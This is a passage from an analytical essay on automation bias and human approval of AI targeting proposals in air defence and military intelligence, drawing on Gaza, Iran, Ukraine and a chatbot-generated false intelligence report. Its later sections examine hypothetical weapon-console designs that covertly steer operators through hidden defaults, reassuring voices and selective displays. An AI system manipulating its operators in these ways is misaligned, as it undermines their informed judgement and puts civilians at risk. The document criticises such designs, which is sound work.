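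The comparison supports that modest conclusion. It can't show which service's training was better, because it covers a handful of disasters and leaves out how many engagements each system handled correctly. The death tolls don't show this either, since an airliner carries far more people than a combat aircraft. The crews also faced different problems. Patriot's guidance dealt partly with ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, blamed Patriot's displays, software and operating rules as well as its crews.

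The contrast in training is also less clear than it seems. The Navy manual was published three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it can't be used to establish what that crew had learned. Its training was also meant to make actions "almost second nature", which sounds much like a drill. If time was short and an aircraft did not identify itself correctly, the manual's instruction was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this advice and distrusted its equipment could still shoot down an airliner.

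A trial within one service would give better evidence. Half of a group of Patriot crews could practise on cases where the system was wrong while the rest continued their usual drills. Testing both groups later on the same console could show the effect of the new training.

### Having to explain the decision

In Skitka's experiments, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task were more likely to follow its wrong instructions and to miss events it had not announced. Making operators accountable, by telling them that they will have to explain their choices, might restore that sense of responsibility and so reduce such errors. However, relying on the aid may have caused the students' feelings rather than resulted from them.

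In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues reported that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias in two sample populations. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

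In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) imposed accountability on professional pilots in simulated flights and found no significant change in their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but the researchers found this only by searching the results afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check their instruments more often, in which case imposing accountability would not make careless pilots more careful. Professionals may also have less room to improve than students, because they are used to answering for what they do.

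*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment with a task closer to an air-defence operator's. In it, 52 students did simulated combat identification with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. Accountability may have led them to check the poor aid more carefully, but the difference in errors could also disappear if accountable students did worse with the better aid. The groups were also small. If the students were split evenly, each combination of aid and accountability had only 13. The result is promising but does not establish whether accountability would help a crew.

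Accountability could increase automation bias, depending on what operators expect to be blamed for. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that an operator who overrides the machine may take the blame personally if the override goes wrong, whereas one who approves a harmful recommendation can blame the machine.

A simple calculation shows how. Let *p* be the operator's estimate of the chance that a proposal is mistaken, *A* the blame for approving a mistake and *R* the blame for refusing a real threat. Refusing brings less expected blame when:

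*pA* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If attacking a wrong target and refusing to attack a real threat bring equal blame, the operator should refuse whenever the target is more likely than not to be wrong. If refusing to attack a real threat brings four times as much blame, the operator is safer approving unless the chance of a wrong target exceeds 80%. The operator would then approve a missile launch at an object with a 51% chance of being an airliner. If attacking a wrong target brought four times as much blame instead, the threshold would fall to 20% and the operator would let more real threats through.

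A commander who wants accountability to improve judgement should review approvals as well as refusals, including those that turned out well. Reviewers should look at what the operator could see at the time, because a reasonable decision made in four seconds can still have a terrible result. Legal responsibility is a separate question, and operators will probably disclose less in a review meant to help them learn if they fear their answers could be used in court.

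### Does training respect the operator more?

There is a good ethical case for preferring training to nudges. Operators know that they are being taught, can question the instructor and can later decide that a lesson doesn't fit a particular case. A nudge such as a default setting works whether or not they understand it. Training can also make operators less dependent on the machine. For example, an operator who can recognise an airliner's climb may catch a mistake that the system's confidence score would not reveal.

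The strength of this case depends on the training. Soldiers train under orders, and a drill can leave less room for judgement than a badly designed screen. If an instructor makes crews press "approve" hundreds of times until they do it without thinking, they may carry the habit to every console they use. As Devitt argues, training doesn't speed up careful reflection, so in the last four seconds even a well-trained operator relies on something close to a reflex. The ethical difference from nudging is that a good instructor has already shown the crew why that reflex is usually right and when it fails, and has let them argue about it.

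Skills also fade when people rarely use them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe this concern about airline pilots, who seldom have to take over in difficult conditions because automation handles most flying. In 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. A confusing flurry of alerts contributed, so lost skill was at most part of the cause. An air-defence operator whose system is right 95% of the time similarly has few natural opportunities to practise catching its mistakes.

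Training can also go out of date even when operators remember it. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. After two crashes that killed 346 people, American investigators found that pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing had assumed they would. If an update to an air-defence system fixes its errors with airliners but introduces new ones with drones, crews trained on the old version will be suspicious of the wrong proposals. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggest that organisations may need to requalify users when technology changes.

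Refresher courses take up more of operators' time than a change to the screen. If 60 operators each train for four hours a month, the force gives up 240 working hours each month, or 30 eight-hour shifts. A changed default needs testing and maintenance but takes up none of the operators' time afterwards. Training that improved detection by only a percentage point or two would be hard to justify if it took that many hours.

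Stress is a further problem for training. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that people tend to defer to machines more under the pressure typical of war. An operator might therefore spot every planted mistake in a classroom but approve similar ones during an attack. A nudge such as a default of refusal has an advantage here because it still takes effect when an operator freezes, though it also lets real threats through. A force that chooses training instead should test crews weeks after the course, without warning and with several objects approaching at once, and measure whether they rely on the system too little as well as too much.

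## When human approval becomes a formality

Even a well-trained air-defence crew can end up approving almost everything the machine proposes. The crew may have too little time to check, refusing may take more effort than approving, or superiors may count only approvals as work done. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the armed force can still truthfully say that a person approved every attack. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, American commanders distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction makes little practical difference if operators approve whatever the machine proposes.

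### How approval becomes the easy choice

A short time limit favours whatever the operator can do without checking. Suppose a trained operator needs 12 seconds to compare a label with the object's height, speed and transponder code, but the countdown lasts six. The operator can do little more than read the label and press a button. A reviewer can find out whether the countdown is too short by removing it and timing how long operators take to notice a planted mistake. The reviewer can also look at decision times on ordinary shifts. People who examine the evidence usually take longer over doubtful objects, so an operator who spends two seconds on every object is probably not examining the evidence.

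Refusal can also take more work than approval. An operator might approve with one press, but have to choose a reason from a menu, type a note and call a superior to refuse. Each step may be justified, since a refusal can leave a base undefended, but together they make approval the less tiring choice for an operator who is reviewing the hundredth object.

A reviewer should count the mental work an interface requires as well as the button presses. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that the display on the USS Vincennes did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing. During combat, the crew had to compare readings from different times and calculate the change in their heads, on scratch pads or on a calculator. They needed time for this arithmetic to see that the aircraft was climbing.

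A quota can lead operators to approve mistaken targets even when they recognise the mistakes. If a planning team must submit 40 targets by evening and has 50 proposals, 15 of them mistaken, it can refuse only ten. At least five mistaken targets will go forward, however good the team's judgement is. Reviewers can check whether operators refuse fewer proposals when demand for targets rises, even though the machine has become no more accurate. They can also ask whether superiors count a careful refusal as work when evaluating an officer.

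A confident label such as "hostile missile" presents an inference as an observation. A display that reads "Speed and heading fit a missile; no transponder signal" gives the operator evidence to check. A reviewer can test the label's influence by showing the same case to some operators with the label and to others without it.

A high approval rate does not prove that approval has become a formality, since most proposals may be right. A very low refusal rate is more revealing. Let *e* be the share of proposals that are mistaken and *r* the share that operators refuse. Even if every refusal is justified, then:

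share of mistakes caught ≤ *r* / *e*

A crew that refuses 1% of the machine's proposals when 5% are mistaken catches at most a fifth of the mistakes. To calculate this limit, a reviewer needs a reliable estimate of how often the machine is wrong, which requires investigating what happened after past attacks and refusals.

### Distance and the moral buffer

An operator's psychological distance from the victim is harder to detect in a log. Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2004 and 2006 that a weapon's interface can act as a "moral buffer", a layer such as a screen or an automated recommendation that allows people to distance themselves from the harm they do.

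Cummings starts with physical distance. Some missiles can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, and she cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman's claim that soldiers often refuse to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refuse to fire from far away. A screen can add emotional distance by making an attack resemble a video game. She criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning "certain death" feel more detached.

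People may come to treat the computer as responsible. In one study, interviews with 29 male computer science students suggested that even these experienced users held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. If the computer also looks like a legitimate authority, operators may feel that they are only following its recommendation and so be less inclined to question it, even though the law and their commanders still treat the decision as theirs.

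Cummings gives a hospital example of this change. A program called APACHE helps doctors judge whether further treatment would be futile, and its designers recommend that doctors treat its output only as advice when they decide about life support. Because APACHE's recommendations had been consistently accurate, she feared that overworked staff might begin to follow them by default and tell themselves that the computer had made the decision. She does not report a hospital where this happened.

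Cummings's main experimental evidence is Stanley Milgram's research on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. By her account, 70% of participants refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was out of sight. The 70% comes from a version in which participants also had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. When the victim was only in the same room, 60% refused.

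In Milgram's experiments, distance from the victim had a large effect on obedience, but the authority was a man standing beside the participant. When he gave his orders by telephone, most participants disobeyed, which is a reason to doubt that a screen would have the same power. Salatino and colleagues' drone experiment is better evidence for what Cummings calls a moral buffer, because cadets reported feeling less responsible when they worked with an AI. But feeling less responsible does not necessarily lead to worse decisions, and Cummings did not test whether it does.

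An operator's physical distance from a target does not always match their emotional distance from it. A drone operator thousands of miles away may watch a person through a camera for hours, while an air-defence operator may see only a symbol for an aircraft a few miles away. A reviewer can ask what operators know about the people they might hit, and whether they learn what an attack did. The reviewer can also show one group of operators the label "Track 4417" and another "Track 4417, possible airliner, about 180 people aboard", with the same radar data. If the second group refuses to fire more often, the reviewer should check whether it is recognising more airliners or has just become reluctant to fire at anything.

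### What officers said about Lavender

The best-known allegation that approval became a formality concerns Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the investigation, saying that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's decisions early in the war, despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time. Officers told the magazine they might spend about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

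The Israeli military rejected this description in a statement to the *Guardian* that month. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts contradict each other about what the software did, but not necessarily about the checking, because officers under pressure may skip an independent examination that the rules require. The undisputed facts are that the military had such a database, that officers described its use in this way and that the military denied their description. The claims about hasty approval and the 10% error rate remain allegations, though they come from several anonymous sources with direct experience.

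If the officers' account is right, more time might not have helped much. Checking that a target is a man can reveal that the system has picked out a woman, but not that it has mistaken a male civilian for a militant. An officer could make this check perfectly on every name and still miss nearly all the errors that mattered. With 10% of the names wrong, officers would have had to refuse at least 5% of all names to catch even half of the mistakes. Records of refusals and of the time officers spent on each name could settle much of the dispute.

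### Two cases from the war with Iran

On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the cause was probably outdated data. The role of the Maven Smart System, the command-and-control software that the American company Palantir makes for the Pentagon, remains unclear.

The school was one of 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. If the records still listed the building as a military site, a reviewer who spent an hour on them might also have approved the strike. The reviewer would have needed newer evidence, such as a recent photograph, to catch the error.

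The other case involved a false intelligence report, not an autonomous weapon. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes a report that had circulated across the US military that spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship but called off the operation after discovering that the report was wrong. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

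Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* recounts the error as CNN's sources described it. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting, and sent it out. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the operation.

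By then, military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board, although Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the boarding preparations to only two of the sources. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon and the regional command that supplied the cargo information did not respond to CNN's questions. The later stories all retell CNN's report, so they do not independently confirm it.

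Keating says the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it goes further than the published facts, because nobody has reported whether the analyst had other evidence that contradicted the chatbot. The accounts show more clearly that the standard format made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence, so readers had no particular reason to question it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention doubts about their sources. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

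Some of CNN's sources described wider problems, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. They said that AI was pressuring analysts to work faster, that younger analysts were more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny, and that the government had no single standard for verifying its output. A source quoted by Hindustan Times said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. These are impressions from unnamed people, not measurements. An armed force could test the claim about younger analysts by giving analysts of different ages the same planted errors.

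If the sources are right, the incident also shows that a human check can work even after many people have accepted a mistake. Officials still had time to reread the report while the ship was at sea, but an air-defence crew with a few seconds left would not have time for such a check.

### High volumes and scarce operators in Ukraine

Ukraine uses AI in targeting on a very large scale. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, a Ukrainian system called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in footage from drones and cameras. Avengers does not fire weapons, and people confirm the targets, decide which ones to use scarce munitions on and manage the risk of escalation.

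The article raises the question of when exhausted staff begin to approve recommendations they can no longer properly evaluate. It describes this as a growing risk but documents no case in Ukraine. It says observers have already seen such rubber-stamping in Gaza but cites no source, so the claim adds nothing to the evidence about Lavender.

Answering the article's question requires knowing the number of reviewers as well as the figure of 12,000. One person working day and night would have about 50 seconds for each asset, whereas 100 people working 40 hours a week would have 20 minutes. Staff may also discard most of the assets at a glance because they have no weapons available to attack them. A better measure would be the time staff spend on the targets they attack.

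Ukraine has strong reasons to rely on machines and to move people away from the front. The Cipher Brief reports that one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and that front-line units have only 50–60% of their authorised strength. The defence minister wants operators to be able to control drones from anywhere in the country. If Cummings is right, this distance could strengthen the moral buffer, but it would also keep operators alive, and they may judge more carefully in a quiet room than under fire.

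Another Ukrainian system, the Octopus interceptor, attacks incoming drones without asking a person to approve each interception. During a mass attack, waiting for approval could cause more deaths than it prevents. The article suggests that it may sometimes be more ethical to admit that people cannot keep up than to retain their approval in name only. This is persuasive for a weapon that attacks drones, as long as it can distinguish them from crewed aircraft, but much less so for a system that proposes attacks on people.

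### Does deference weaken moral judgement?

An operator who approves attacks by habit for long enough may lose the ability to judge them independently. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this "moral deskilling". In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she argues that moral judgement is partly a skill, which people acquire by making decisions and seeing the results. If machines take over the decisions, people get less practice. On this view, an air-defence operator who has followed the system for two years could be worse at recognising a wrongful attack than on the first day, and so less able to catch the system's rare mistakes.

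The best evidence for part of this claim comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth is also a visual skill, which may fade differently from the ability to recognise that an attack would be wrong.

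Direct evidence about operators is missing. Tossell and colleagues tested their cadets' moral judgement only after the three-month course, so they could not show whether working with the assistant had weakened it. Cummings cites the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who argued that too much automation degrades skill, but his work was not about moral skill.

A better test would follow new operators for a year. Half would work with the machine as usual, and the other half would also decide some cases alone each week and discuss them afterwards. Every few months, both groups would judge unfamiliar cases without the machine, including some with a clear right answer, such as whether to attack soldiers who are surrendering. The researchers should give them plenty of time and tell them the cases matter. If the first group does as well as the second, its members have kept the skill, and any failures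 on shift come from lack of time or effort. If it does worse, the evidence of deskilling becomes much stronger.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Operators who have stopped looking may need a slower pace or better incentives, but those who have lost the skill need practice. Machines could provide some of that practice, and the word "upskilling" in Vallor's title allows for this possibility.

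### How safeguards wear out

Forced checks and warnings can become formalities too. Suppose an operator must tick "I have compared the transponder code" before approving an attack. In the first week, the operator looks at the code before ticking the box. After 2,000 correct codes, the operator ticks it in half a second without looking, but the log shows the same entry. Asking the operator to enter the code's last two digits would require at least a glance, though it takes longer and doesn't guarantee that the operator thinks about what the code means. A reviewer can occasionally plant an airliner's code to see which operators notice.

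Other people then rely on the check. Suppose a crew receives 1,000 proposals, 50 of them mistaken. It takes its forced check seriously and approves 932, including 20 of the mistakes. A second team catches half of those, so 10 get through. Some months later, the crew has begun to click through the check and approves all of another 1,000 proposals, which also include 50 mistakes. If the second team still catches half, 25 get through. But if the commander has disbanded that team because the crew seemed reliable, all 50 get through.

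Adding more people does not necessarily solve this problem. Cummings cites research on "social loafing" that found people feel less responsible for a task when they share it. She suspects that operators may also pass some of the responsibility to the computer. She suggests designing systems that need as few decision-makers as possible. Her advice seems to conflict with Arkin's rule that two people must agree before lifting a prohibition. A force could reduce the conflict by giving each person a separate task. One might check whether the object is an airliner and the other whether the orders allow the attack, so that neither can assume the other has done both.

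Commanders may also remove safeguards deliberately. During a heavy attack, a commander might reasonably switch off a four-second delay because proposals are expiring. The attack ends, nothing has gone wrong, and nobody switches the delay back on. But one uneventful night is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Suppose the delay prevents one wrong engagement in every 500 proposals on average. If the commander switches it off for a night with 200 proposals, there is about a 67% chance that no additional mistake will happen.

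Pressure can also come from higher up. Hindustan Times reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" when he announced the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026. He did not say that this included checks on operators' screens. But someone whose superiors want faster results can easily see a daily delay as a bureaucratic barrier, even if it prevents a rare accident.

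A force can make such removals temporary by having the delay return automatically after a few hours, unless someone outside the crew renews the exception. The Cipher Brief recommends that commanders write a short statement for each type of mission, explaining where people are involved, why, and how the arrangement affects speed, survival and the risk of escalation. The statement would be more useful if it also included a standard that a reviewer could test, such as the share of planted mistakes that a crew must catch at the pace of a real attack. A crew that falls below the standard needs more time, better evidence or fewer proposals. If none of these is possible, commanders should stop counting its approval as a safeguard and set tighter limits in advance on where, when and at what the weapon may fire.

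## Where influence on an operator becomes manipulation

A commander who finds that an air-defence crew approves nearly every proposed attack may be tempted to correct this without telling the crew. Designers could change what happens when the countdown ends, or show the crew more about nearby aircraft and less about the base. Such changes might prevent wrong attacks, but they might also be manipulation, which earlier sections defined loosely as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Writers disagree about exactly what that involves, so some designs count as manipulation on one account but not on another.

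### Three accounts of manipulation

Cass Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the book that popularised nudging. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he counts an attempt to influence a choice as manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently" engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He thinks nudges generally do not manipulate. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he says that AI, algorithms and social media have created a particular capacity to manipulate people.

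The word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition makes manipulation a matter of degree. Without it, a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice might count as a manipulator. Sunstein considers subliminal advertising clearly manipulative and a road sign about deer clearly not. He also requires intent, so a screen that misleads operators by accident does not manipulate them. People who discover they have been manipulated tend to feel used and ask why they weren't allowed to decide for themselves, but Sunstein's standard is whether the influence sufficiently engaged their judgement, regardless of whether they think it did.

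Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion through the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She could persuade them by pointing out that summer customers shop in the evening or by offering overtime pay, or she could coerce them by threatening their jobs. In each case the staff know what she is doing and can explain afterwards why they stayed, which someone who has been manipulated may be unable to do.

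Their test is therefore whether the person is aware of the influence. Someone can respond irrationally to an open influence without being manipulated, and can also be manipulated into a rational decision. One of their examples is Uber's app, which told drivers who tried to stop work that they were, for instance, $10 away from making $330. The target was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal. A weapons console could exploit the same weakness with a message such as "Three more approvals to clear the queue".

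In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle published a third theory, which Susser and colleagues call the most systematic account. Noggle treats beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators move these levers away from the ideal by deceiving, tempting or needlessly frightening people.

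In Noggle's version, the manipulator's own beliefs determine which settings are ideal, so a designer who sincerely thinks a weapon never makes mistakes could encourage blind trust in it without manipulating anyone. The philosopher Anne Barnhill avoids this result by using an objective standard tied to the target's interests. Sunstein objects that her definition leaves out manipulation that benefits its target, such as a trick that gets someone to buy a car they end up loving. Barnhill's standard also suits shoppers better than weapon operators, whose decisions mostly affect other people. For operators, the most useful version of Noggle's idea is probably to ask whether a design leads them away from a sound judgement of the evidence.

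Susser and colleagues object to Noggle's theory for a different reason. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. The theory seems to count this as manipulation, because your friends have created a desire you have no good reason to act on. Susser and colleagues disagree, because you can feel the temptation and the choice is still yours. An officer who shouts "They're killing our people!" at a hesitating crew would be a similar case. The shout may make the crew angrier than the evidence warrants, but every operator knows who is trying to influence them and how.

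### Four designs for one screen

Suppose a manufacturer offers four features for an air-defence screen. The first is a forced check, announced in training, that asks operators for their own judgement first. The second, which nobody has mentioned to the crew, is a default that makes the system fire when the countdown ends. The third is a warm, human-like voice that says "This one looks fine" with every proposal, however doubtful. The fourth is a display that gives accurate figures for how many people are aboard nearby airliners but leaves out how many live around the base, where a missile might land.

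The table applies the three accounts to these features. Sunstein and Susser et al. wrote mainly about consumers, voters and workers, so its answers are inferences from their definitions.

| Is it manipulation? | Sunstein: too little appeal to reflection | Susser and colleagues: hidden and exploits a weakness | Noggle: leads away from good reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced forced check | No, if operators have time to think | No, because they know about it | No, unless the question is slanted |
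| Undisclosed default | Yes, if designers use it to steer decisions | Yes, if it exploits inattention or hesitation | Yes, if it leaves operators with a false belief |
| Reassuring voice | Largely, because it gives them nothing to assess | Yes, if they don't notice its effect | Yes for a doubtful proposal, no if it calms a panic |
| Selective display | Partly, because they can still weigh what they see | Yes, if nobody has told them about the selection | Yes, if it distorts the overall risk |

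The undisclosed default is hard to classify. If an operator is still reading when time runs out, they have made no decision for the default to influence. The system has decided for them, which is a loss of control rather than manipulation. But an unsure operator might let the time run out, believing that this counts as a refusal, and the weapon would then fire. If the designers meant to exploit such hesitation, the design would probably count as manipulation under all three accounts. If they merely forgot to mention the default in the manual, Sunstein would not call it manipulation, but the design would still be unacceptable because it would put an airliner in just as much danger.

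An operator who hears a machine's voice may not notice its effect. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* draws on Lucy Suchman's research on how people deal with machines. People who can't see how a machine works tend to attribute intentions to it, and the more sophisticated it seems, the more they treat it as the expert and themselves as novices. Schwarz also cites a 2017 master's thesis which found that military personnel perceived autonomous weapons as having a kind of mind. A friendly voice might strengthen this impression, although Holbrook and colleagues found that a human appearance added little to a robot's influence.

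If a trial showed that the voice had no effect, the designers might claim they had manipulated nobody. T. M. Wilkinson, one of the philosophers Sunstein discusses, would agree, because he defines manipulation as successful influence. Sunstein defines it as an attempt, as do Susser and colleagues, so they could still object to what the designers were trying to do. On Noggle's account, the same voice might help a panicking crew if it brought their fear closer to what the situation warranted.

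Sunstein says that giving people facts is rarely manipulative, but he makes an exception for disclosures that focus attention on one aspect of a situation and make it seem more important than it is. In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, a summary of his later book, he also lists hiding crucial information among the manipulator's methods. The selective display could both exaggerate the importance of one aspect and hide crucial information.

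Accurate numbers can mislead too. Sunstein imagines officials warning that some habit will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises only from 1 to 3 in 100,000. He considers this mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves lives. The equivalent on the air-defence screen would be the warning "Triple the usual risk of hitting an airliner" when the risk had risen from 1 to 3 in 1,000.

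He is more lenient towards messages that stress losses rather than gains, such as what people lose by not saving energy, because the people reading them can still weigh up the overall effects. A householder can do that over several evenings, but an operator who reads "Refuse and lose 40 soldiers" with four seconds left can't. The same message might therefore be acceptable in a planning room but manipulative on a console.

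This is a problem for Sunstein's account. If manipulation means too little appeal to reflection, almost everything on a console that gives operators four seconds to decide might count as manipulation, because they have no time to reflect on any of it. Sunstein acknowledges that some judgements are properly automatic, and credits Barnhill with the point. In a commentary on his article, Barnhill (2016) discusses the manipulation of responses that properly involve no deliberation. A trained operator who recognises an airliner's climb in one second has not reasoned badly. For such decisions, it makes more sense to ask whether operators had a fair chance to examine and question the design beforehand.

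### Does military discipline amount to consent?

Soldiers accept a great deal of influence that civilians would resent. They obey orders they dislike, and instructors deliberately change how they react under fire. A hidden nudge may seem minor in comparison. Sunstein's view that individual consent can justify manipulation gives this argument some support. For example, a smoker who desperately wants to quit might welcome being manipulated into it.

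But a soldier who receives an order knows who gave it and what it requires, so they can ask questions or object, and they must refuse if it is clearly unlawful. They can't refuse an influence they don't know about. As Susser and colleagues point out, even someone under threat still decides whether to comply, and some people have refused at gunpoint.

Schwarz adds that an operator usually knows something about the training, preferences and prejudices of the commander giving an order. If the order would put people with darker skin at greater risk, the operator may know enough to challenge it. The same bias inside an AI system's data is much harder to see. An undisclosed nudge is even harder to challenge, because the operator doesn't know about it.

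The legal scholar Saira Mohamed regards illegal orders as an abuse of authority that affects the subordinate's agency (cited in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). If a commander wrongs a soldier by openly ordering an unlawful attack, secretly steering them into it seems worse, because it also takes away the chance to refuse.

Joining an armed force is also very general consent. A patient who enters a hospital hasn't agreed to every operation the surgeons might perform. An armed force could ask operators for more specific consent, such as permission to plant false targets on their screens at unannounced times. Even that consent would mean little from a conscript, or from a volunteer who expects that refusing would end their career. Operators should be able to decline without their superiors learning who did.

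### If no screen is neutral

Designers can reply that they influence operators whatever they do, because no screen is neutral. Sunstein accepts that every description of a risk frames it somehow, but he denies that all framing is manipulation. Schwarz also rejects the idea that technology is neutral. She says that interfaces often prompt people, without their noticing, towards behaviour that may be wrong for a fast-moving fight, and she sees this as a reason to worry about autonomous weapons rather than an excuse for their designers.

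The designers' reply shows that choosing a default is not wrong in itself, but not that they may conceal the default or choose it for a bad reason. Suppose a manufacturer makes the "approve" button larger because its customers judge the system by how many targets it engages. The manufacturer had to choose some size for the buttons, but it didn't have to base that choice on sales.

Sunstein would not call accidental effects manipulation. But once an armed force learns from a trial that a layout makes crews approve 15 more of every 100 doubtful objects, keeping that layout is a choice the force should be able to justify to the crews.

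### Civilian lives and the operator's autonomy

A much better argument for hidden steering is that it could stop a crew from shooting down an airliner with 200 people aboard. Those lives seem to matter far more than the operator's autonomy, and the passengers never agreed to risk them so that a stranger could make an uninfluenced decision.

One common objection to manipulation rests, according to Sunstein, on the belief that people are the best judges of their own interests, which he associates with John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. That is a good reason to let people choose their own mortgages, but the objection is also much weaker here because an air-defence operator is mainly choosing for others. Sunstein accepts that police may manipulate kidnappers to stop a kidnapping. Shany and Shereshevsky consider human choice in war extremely valuable, but they allow that a dramatic reduction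 in harm might outweigh that value.

Steering operators can destroy the independence that makes them useful. Suppose the machine makes 50 mistakes. In 40, it misidentifies scheduled airliners as missiles, a problem the designers know about. The other ten are of kinds nobody has foreseen, such as misidentifying a medical flight on an unusual route. An unsteered operator catches half of each group. The designers then secretly steer operators to hesitate over scheduled routes and trust the machine elsewhere. The operators now catch 90% of the foreseen mistakes but only 10% of the others.

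| Mistakes caught | Unsteered operator | Steered operator |
|---|---|---|
| 40 foreseen, 10 unforeseen | 25 | 37 |
| 10 foreseen, 40 unforeseen | 25 | 13 |

With these invented figures, steering helps only if the designers have foreseen more than half of the mistakes. If an enemy changed tactics, or an update fixed the problem with airliners, steering that had helped could start to do harm. Operators who didn't know about the steering would have no reason to adjust for it.

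Designers may be able to protect airline passengers without concealing anything from the operator. If they know that the system confuses scheduled airliners with missiles, they can tell operators so in training, display the flight number or require a second approval near civil routes. Hidden steering can be seriously defended only if it saves more lives than every open alternative, and a force that defends it on those grounds should have tested the alternatives first.

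### Is it safer to steer towards restraint?

Shany and Shereshevsky point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not oblige them to. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was allowed to shoot him but chose not to, partly because a man holding up his trousers looked like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

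Shany and Shereshevsky think such stories show why people should keep control of weapons even if machines would obey the law more reliably. If an autonomous weapon attacks every lawful target, nobody can hold back out of compassion, principle or even a whim, and the target can no longer hope that someone will.

This seems to favour nudges towards restraint, because a soldier who spares a lawful target generally breaks no law of war, while one who attacks a civilian might. But if Orwell's rifle had contained a hidden device that made the trigger harder to pull whenever the target was unarmed, the man might have survived, but Orwell would not have chosen to spare him. Shany and Shereshevsky consider a similar case, an autonomous weapon that imitates human restraint. They accept that it would weaken their legal argument, but are less sure that it would weaken their argument from choice, because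 programmers would have scripted the mercy too. An operator whom designers secretly steer towards restraint is somewhere between Orwell and that weapon.

Orwell's example is also a poor guide to air defence, because a missile carries no one, so letting a real one through saves nobody and puts lives at risk. An enemy who learns that crews hesitate to fire on objects flying civil routes could send drones along those routes. The case for favouring restraint is strongest when the possible target is a person who poses no immediate danger and the operator has time to look again.

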